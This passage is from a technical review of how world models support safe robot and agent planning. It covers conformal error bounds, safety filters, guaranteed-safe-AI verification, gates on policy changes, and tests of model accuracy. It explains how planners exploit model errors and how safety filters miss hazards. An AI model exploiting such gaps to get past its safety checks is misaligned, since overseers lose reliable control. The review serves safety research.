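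This argument requires exchangeability, which means that the transitions are equally likely in any order, so the next one could just as well have been any of the recorded ones. A planner breaks this assumption because it chooses the action. Suppose it compares 100 candidate actions at each step, and the error exceeds the limit for 5 of them. In model exploitation, those 5 errors make bad actions look better than the other 95, so the planner picks one of the 5 every time. The limit then fails at every step, although it holds for 95 per cent of the candidates.

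*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal limits with tubes for robots that observe only camera images. A network estimates the shape of the latent error for each state and action, and conformal prediction sets its scale. The planner propagates this error through the plan, accounting for the feedback that will correct it, and requires the whole tube to stay among latents that a calibrated classifier accepts. A second tube keeps the corrections within the motors' limits. In simulated and real tasks, including picking up objects and handling a rope, the method reached more goals and was safer than the comparison planners.

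To limit the total risk over a plan of T steps to δ, Nath and colleagues allow a risk of δ/T at each step. A total risk of 5 per cent over 20 steps requires at least 399 recorded transitions. With fewer transitions, the method returns an infinite error limit. A total risk of 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps would require about a million transitions, which is close to the figure from the total variation bound.

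They state that the errors made while the planner is in control must be exchangeable with the recorded errors. To make this more plausible, they record data from varied rollouts and confine the planner to a region that contains most of the recorded latents. This keeps the planner away from unfamiliar states, but within the region it can still favour the actions whose outcomes the model predicts least accurately.

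### Limits that hold for every action at once

A bound on model error that holds for all states and actions at once still holds for whichever action the planner chooses. Lederer and colleagues prove such a bound for Gaussian processes. With a chosen probability, the model's error is everywhere less than a multiple of its estimated uncertainty plus a small constant. They assume that the prior describes the unknown dynamics correctly and that the steepness of those dynamics is bounded.

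*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to let a robot learn by trial and error. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator. Before each new action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then returning to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the robot may try an action with an estimated remaining cost of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5.

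The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. When the robot practises inside its world model, an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over. This encourages the robot to find behaviour that collects more reward without triggering the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than other methods on two collections of simulated tasks, and they also tested it on a real robot.

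The theorem shows that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every learning episode. The constraint caps the average discounted cost, so satisfying it does not rule out accidents. The theorem also assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the error limits hold everywhere, and that the designer knows how sharply the dynamics can change. The experiments used neural networks as the model, and nobody can verify those limits for a neural network in the way the theorem requires.

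The penalty is large because the proof has to be conservative. It contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for a discount factor of 0.99, and it grows as the system's random noise shrinks. With little noise, two close predictions hardly overlap, which is also why total variation distance treats a near miss as a complete error.

### Safety filters that run on a world model

A safety filter checks each action a planner proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. A classifier learns from labelled images to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has occurred. The filter then learns a safety value inside the world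 model:

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the best V that any action can reach next

If V is negative, the model predicts a failure no matter what the robot does. In one recorded sequence, V was already negative at step 14, when the arm had pushed two blocks too hard, and the blocks had fallen over by step 28.

In a simulated task of lifting one block from between two others, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. With the filter, a real robot arm trained on demonstrations that encouraged a bad grip spilled sweets in 63.6 per cent fewer runs, but it still spilled some in about a quarter of runs. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed filter could assure safety only relative to the data used to build its world model and classifier.

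A gap in the training data can make a safety filter too cautious or too permissive, depending on what the model predicts there. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated positions as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the opposite case, where the model can wrongly predict harmless outcomes in unfamiliar situations and the filter then lets the robot continue. To prevent this, they treat states as unsafe where several predictors disagree.

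*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that predictors can agree and all be wrong. In a simulated driving test, Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictors' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle under the earlier filters. Their own filter measures the error between each predicted latent and the one the encoder derives from the next image. When this error grows, the filter considers a wider range of latents around the next prediction and acts on the worst safety value among them. With this filter, the car turned away in time.

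They set the width of that range with adaptive conformal inference, which widens the limit after each miss and narrows it otherwise. Let α be the target share of misses, λ the rate of adjustment and T the number of steps. Without any assumption about where the data come from, the actual share differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ)

For α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this is 19 percentage points after 100 steps and about 2 after 1,000. The filter caps the range, which adds another term and again requires assuming that whole trajectories are exchangeable. The guarantee covers only the long-run share of steps that are misses, so all the misses could fall in the seconds before a collision.

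Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested what a filter can do if the latent state no longer represents the hazard, in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze containing one randomly placed block, which only the camera shows. An action counts as hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. They used 598 recorded hazards to calibrate three filters to accept 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

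| What the filter reads | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| A latent trained for prediction and safety together | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2 per cent target, within statistical error, but the first accepted 15 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. The target is an average over all hazards, and walls caused enough of them to hide the failure. To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, while the separate encoder's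 filter got both right in 86 per cent of them.

The first filter also had to reject too many safe actions to meet its target, because it could not detect where the block was. To measure this problem, Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells and compute the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe actions to catch every recorded hazard. The overlap was about 96 per cent for the planner's latent and 45 per cent for the separate encoder.

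With no filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. The separate encoder's filter kept the success rate at 72 per cent and reduced contacts to about 7 per cent. However, Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions and left the extension to planner-chosen actions for future work. The target also applies to each hazardous proposal separately. If a planner proposed a hazard at each of 60 steps, and the filter had an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each one, the filter would have a 70 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

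### What guaranteed safe AI asks of a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees of this kind to powerful AI systems. The framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

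This requires much more of the world model than any planner does. The model has to cover every effect that the specification mentions, for any output the AI might produce, and include its own uncertainty, because the verifier takes the model as given. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much trust they deserve, with learned black-box simulators low, probabilistic causal models audited by human experts higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws higher still. Such a proof would amount to proving a simulation relation between the model and the physical world.

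Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to symbols and carry over to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. He considers the most serious threats too complex to model and their starting conditions impractical to measure. A model need not be exact to support a proof, which answers part of the objection. It can allow for everything the real world can do and more, as in an approximate simulation. But a model that allows for everything people and organisms might do could leave the verifier unable to approve any action.

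Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. The robot planners of 2026 contain small versions of all three parts, but they rank low on the scale. In the system built by Nath and colleagues, the world model is a trained network, the specification is a classifier trained on labelled images, and the assumption that the data are exchangeable connects both to reality. On the simpler task, Younger's planner could certify 58 to 97 per cent of its plans, depending on buffer size, but only as solutions to the planning problem inside the model. Extending those certificates to the real system would require evidence that the model covers what that system can do, which faster theorem proving would not provide.

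### Hazards that nobody specified

Even a perfect world model does not protect against a hazard that the specification leaves out. Nakamura and colleagues labelled images in which sweets had spilled. Those labels do not train a filter to stop the arm from striking someone's hand, however accurately the model predicts the blow.

Such gaps can appear even in small experiments. Mootz and colleagues trained all their encoders and classifiers on labels that left out contacts during the pushes, and later evaluated them with more complete labels. They could correct this because a simulator had recorded every contact. In a home or on a road, someone first has to notice that a type of harm is missing from the list.

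*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. The warehouse robot's model A was sufficient only for the task, since it predicted deliveries correctly but never predicted a collision.

Most latent safety filters also fix the set of failures during training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change it later by showing the robot an image of what to avoid. During training, the method treats images from the world model's data as possible constraints, so that the filter learns to respond to new ones. The user still has to think of the hazard, and the encoder's latents must represent it. In the maze, the planner's encoder gave almost identical latents to scenes with the block in different places, so a user could not have used an image to specify the block's position to a filter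 based on those latents.

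## How can one check, before acting, that a model is good enough for a decision?

When an agent with a world model does badly, its developer has to decide whether to improve the model or the planner that uses it. Zhu and colleagues proved that watching the agent does not always reveal which to improve, however many episodes the developer records.

They split the agent's regret by imagining the same planner with a perfect model. Any regret that would remain is due to the planner, and the rest is due to the model. In a task like the one in their proof, an agent presses one of three buttons. Button A never gives points, button B gives 1 point with probability p, and button C always gives 1 point. The world model predicts that no button gives points. The planner considers only A and B, and chooses A when they look equally good. It therefore presses A in every episode and gets no points, as the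 model predicts.

With a perfect model, the planner would press B and earn p points on average. The model's error accounts for p of the lost point, and the planner's failure to consider C accounts for the other 1 − p. Because the agent never presses B, the recordings are the same for every value of p, so the model's error could account for all of the loss or none of it. The safest estimate assigns half a point to each, but it can be wrong by half a point no matter how many episodes are recorded.

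Pressing B repeatedly removes the obstacle, because the payouts reveal p. Zhu and colleagues simulated 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in an action missing from the recordings. Their attributions were right 50 per cent of the time without trials of that action, and always right after enough trials. In a larger task, the developer would also have to run the policy that the planner would choose with a perfect model, which is rarely available outside a simulator. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether there is enough evidence that one proposed change of behaviour is an improvement.

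### Comparing the predicted gain with the possible error

Their method, Dual-Frontier, starts from a reference policy, such as the one the agent already follows. It accepts a proposed alternative only if

S − B − ξ > 0

Here S is the world model's estimate of the proposal's advantage over the reference, B bounds the model's error about that advantage, and ξ allows for error from using a limited number of rollouts. Suppose a model predicts that a new route saves 5 minutes. If the model can be wrong about the difference by 3 minutes and the limited rollouts can add 1 minute of error, the agent takes the new route. If the model can be wrong by 6 minutes, the new route may still be better, but the agent keeps to the old one and the developer collects more data on both routes.

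A planner that replans at every step rarely completes the plan it evaluated, so the predicted advantage may not apply to what the agent ends up doing. The closed-loop version of the gate therefore compares single actions. At each step, it estimates what the agent would gain by taking the proposed action now and following the reference policy afterwards. Let T be S − B − ξ for that comparison. The agent takes the proposed action if T is positive and the reference action otherwise. Zhu and colleagues proved that

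J(gated policy) − J(reference) ≥ sum over all steps of the average of T, counting only accepted actions ≥ 0

Each accepted action raises the expected return by at least T, and these gains add up even though the agent plans again at the next step. This requires the bounds to hold at every state the agent could reach. The theorem concerns averages, so a single episode can still turn out worse than under the reference policy.

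A developer who knows the model's largest one-step error can calculate B with the simulation lemma, counting the error once for each of the two policies. If rewards are exact and at most 1 point per step, and the total variation error is 0.001, B is 0.09 points with 10 steps remaining and 2.45 points with 50 remaining. Early in a long episode, the gate therefore blocks all but large improvements.

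Small advantages also take many trials to confirm. Suppose the reference action succeeds half the time, and the proposed action's success rate is either higher or lower by γ. A test that accepts the better action at least 95 per cent of the time and the worse one at most 5 per cent of the time needs at least 0.166/γ² trials. That is at least 17 trials for a difference of 10 percentage points and about 1,660 for a difference of 1 point.

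One set of trials can be reused for many decisions if it covers every action in every state. In one simulation, 200 comparisons took 664 trials with such a set and 350,400 with new trials for each comparison. But the number of trials needed rises quickly with the accuracy required. For a world with only 16 states and 4 actions, the paper's formula gives about 6.3 million trials to estimate all the transition probabilities to within a total variation distance of 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence.

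Models that predict images have far too many states for this. For them, the developer can set B by conformal prediction, using the errors in earlier comparisons. If the error exceeds B in at most 5 per cent of comparisons and ξ is always large enough, at most 5 per cent of all proposals will be accepted despite bringing no gain. Because this limit is a share of all proposals, a gate that accepts 10 per cent of them could still be accepting useless or harmful changes half the time.

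### How the gate performed

In small simulated worlds with known values, an agent that accepted every change with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.1 per cent of 11,520 cases. The gate reduced this to 0.3 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the gate on language models that call software tools. The agent writes a function call, and a second language model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposes a revision and predicts its consequences. They used a fifth of the requests to calibrate B and the rest to test the gate. The table gives the average success rate over three benchmarks.

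| Agent | Never uses the world model | Always accepts the revision | Uses the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 50.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 50.7% | 92.0% |

Some of the figures behind these averages contradict one another. On the benchmark BFCL v4, the Llama agent succeeded on 22.5 per cent of requests when it always accepted the revision. The gate kept the agent's original call on 44.4 per cent of requests. Even if all of those calls were correct, the gated agent could have succeeded on at most 66.9 per cent of requests (44.4 plus 22.5), but the paper reports 78.1 per cent. The paper describes every rule as choosing between the same two calls, so these numbers cannot all be right. The case for the gate therefore rests on its theorems and the simulated worlds.

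### Measuring how far a decision strays from the data

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to models that generate video. The planner uses the generated outcomes to predict the utility of each candidate action, then picks one action for the whole video. The paper's method, CURE, measures the error in predicted utility after subtracting the error that all the candidate actions share. The root mean square of the remaining error, over the recorded data, is ε.

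CURE also gives each policy a weight α for every action, which is the probability that the policy takes the action divided by the probability that it appears in the data. The regret then satisfies

regret ≤ ε · ‖α_best − α_chosen‖ + average of [û(best) − û(chosen)]

where û is predicted utility and the double bars denote root-mean-square size over the data. The second term is the utility that the planner gives up according to its own model, for example because it prefers to stay close to familiar actions. The first term comes from writing the model's error on each policy as an average over the data, weighted by α. The difference between the two errors is then the average of a product, which cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes.

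Suppose 90 per cent of the actions in the data are A and 10 per cent are B. The distance between always taking A and always taking B is √(1/0.9 + 1/0.1), or 3.3. With ε = 0.05, the first term is 0.17. If only 1 per cent of the actions are B, the distance rises to 10 and the term to 0.50, although the model's measured error is the same.

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so CURE compares the planner with each fixed action b instead:

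certificate for b = predicted advantage over b − ε · ‖α_b − α_chosen‖

It certifies a model if this number is above −τ for every b, where τ is the loss the developer will tolerate. Always taking the same action can be a weak baseline, since the right action may vary from scene to scene. A stricter version therefore applies the test to each scene separately. That version leaves out actions that rarely appear in the data, and one of those could still be much better.

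The four parts of CURE use the certificate to decide what to do next:

- Certify: use the model if it passes.
- Explore: if the model fails and some actions are too rare in the data, carry out those actions, record them and retrain.
- Upweight: train further versions of the model that give more weight to rare actions or to the planner's own choices, and keep the certified version with the largest margin.
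- Rollout: if the model cannot separate the leading actions, generate more videos of them and consider more candidates, but only among actions with enough data.

Kim and colleagues score regret from 0 for the best available action to 1 for a random one. In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks across a table, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers instead trusted the 22 per cent with the most accurate pixel predictions, average regret was 0.49 for those decisions and 0.26 for the rest.

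Part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.38 arises because the experiment mixed models trained on good data with models trained on poor data. The certificate passed 37 per cent of decisions when a quarter of the recordings departed from the default action, but only 4 per cent when 0.5 per cent did. Among the decisions of any one model, the certificate's rank correlation with regret was −0.40, while pixel accuracy's was close to zero. The certificate is therefore still informative when the training data are the same, though less so than the gap between 0.06 and 0.38 suggests.

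The next table averages regret over four tasks and shows which remedy helps when.

| Recordings with a non-default action | No remedy | Upweight only | Rollout only | Explore only | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

When data were scarcest, only new recordings helped much, and some helped more than others. In the block-pushing task, 300 recordings of the missing actions lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number from the original source lowered it only to 0.38, as did recording the actions for which the model's predictions were most uncertain.

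### What an overseer would have to verify

CURE needs the probability of each action in the data, which it estimates from the recordings. The estimates are least reliable for rare actions, where they matter most. If B appears 1 per cent of the time but the estimate is 4 per cent, the distance in the example falls from 10 to 5, and the allowance for error is half what it should be. An overseer can test the estimates because the weights α of any policy should average 1 over the data. In this case, the weights for always taking B would average 0.25.

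It is safer to have the system that collects the data choose some actions at random and log the probability of each. This also deals with hidden reasons for the actions, such as the noise the furnace operators heard. CURE assumes there are no such reasons. For old recordings, an overseer cannot check this assumption from the data alone and would have to ask how people chose the actions.

The conformal version of Dual-Frontier assumes that new comparisons are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Zhu and colleagues point out that changing the model, the reference policy or the way the planner picks its proposals produces a new population of cases, so the developer must calibrate again. An overseer could draw a random sample of proposals that the gate has accepted, try each proposal and the reference action from the same starting point in a simulator or test site, and count how often the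 error exceeds B. If the error never exceeds B in 300 cases, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate among accepted proposals is below 1 per cent.

The overseer also needs evidence that the reference policy is acceptably safe. A gate that accepts only improvements in average reward can still accept a policy that has all the reference's dangers plus new ones, if the extra reward outweighs the reward lost to accidents. The overseer could add a second gate that counts only accidents, but would still need a reference with an acceptable accident record.

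One can also compare the two policies in real episodes, without the world model. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for this too. If an episode has 50 steps that each earn up to 1 point, about 15,000 pairs of episodes are enough to confirm an improvement when the measured gain is 1 point. Certifying a world model is worthwhile only if it takes fewer real episodes than that, or if testing the policies directly would be too dangerous.

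### Can competence prove that a model is accurate?

An overseer who cannot examine a model might try to infer its accuracy from how well the agent performs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem of this kind. It concerns agents that pursue goals made up of as many as n subgoals, in an environment with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Suppose that on every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Then its choices alone reveal the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

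√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent a choice of goals. For example, a robot that will pull a lever 100 times can aim either for the lever to jam at most k times or for it to jam more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot picks the more likely one, so if its choice changes at around k = 30, the lever jams about 30 per cent of the time.

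The bound is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. If an agent manages goals with 101 subgoals at a failure rate δ of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.075 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. Lowering that limit to 0.0001 would require an agent that can manage goals with about 222,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may never have to learn some low-probability transitions. These are often the transitions that concern an overseer worried about accidents.

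The failure rate δ is also hard to establish, because it is measured relative to the best achievable result. When the robot is about to change its choice, even a perfect agent succeeds only about half the time, so one can't determine δ from the raw success rate alone. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with low average error even though the agent failed completely on some goals.

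The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent plans with it. A robot whose trained reflexes make up for a faulty planning model could meet the condition, so meeting it does not show that the planning model is accurate. Poor performance does not show that the model is bad either, since the agent may plan badly with a good one. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model.

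Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original assumptions. The extended theorem covers partially observed environments, and it covers agents that choose at random if their failure rate is below one half. It also requires competence on fewer goals, but it guarantees less accuracy for agents that randomise.

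### Detours and swapped actions

Testers can also put a model in situations that its training data seldom contain. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, only on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal. The researchers then replaced some of the predicted turns with random legal ones, as a closed road might. When 1 per cent of turns were detours, the share of valid routes from a network trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 per cent. At 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. For a network trained on random walks, 97 per cent of routes were still valid when half the turns were detours.

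A model can predict legal next moves accurately and still have such faults, as a simple game shows. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection, a model should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk network failed this test for about half the places they tried.

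They concluded that the networks had no coherent map, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found one in the random-walk network's internal activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. Most of the illegal turns occurred because the network lost track of its position, especially late in a trip that was still far from its destination. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent. The same method of reading positions worked for only 13 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths, so that network did have a poor map. A detour test can thus show that a model is unreliable without showing why, much as the recordings of button A did not reveal the cause. Here too, the researchers separated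 the causes by intervening, this time on the activations.

For models that predict video, a tester should first check that the prediction depends on the action. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes how a model can match its training targets while ignoring the action, because the recorded trajectory behind those targets already contains the action's effect. *EA-WM* (2026) reports a test that kept the first image of a robot about to strike a block with a hammer, but gave the model the instruction and arm movements for adjusting a bottle. The predicted motion changed while the surrounding scene stayed largely the same, so the model was not relying only on the first image. Someone would have to carry out the swapped action to check whether the new prediction is correct.

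After an accident, an investigator may want to know whether a different action would have prevented it in the same conditions. Recordings alone can't answer this, because each one shows the result of only one action. *WhatIf* (2026) gives an example with two possible worlds, which can be illustrated with a drone in a gust that is equally likely to blow left or right. In the first world, the drone goes where the gust pushes it, whichever of two actions it takes. In the second, the first action has the same effect, but the second action sends the drone equally far in the opposite direction to the gust. In both worlds, the drone is equally likely to end up on the left or right under either action, so no number of recordings can tell the worlds apart. A planner that must act before the gust arrives can choose well without knowing which world it is in, but the investigator needs to know to work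 out what the other action would have done.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy. To estimate the outcome of an action that wasn't taken, it starts with the observed outcome and adds the difference the model predicts between the two actions. Suppose a boat drifts 5 metres from a dock when the model predicted 2, and the model predicts 1 for another action. The estimate for that action is 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 metres. On four simulators, this raised the share of outcome variation that the models explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. The method works over short steps when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. It can fail at sudden changes such as collisions, or when the disturbance alters the strength of the action, as ice weakens a car's braking.
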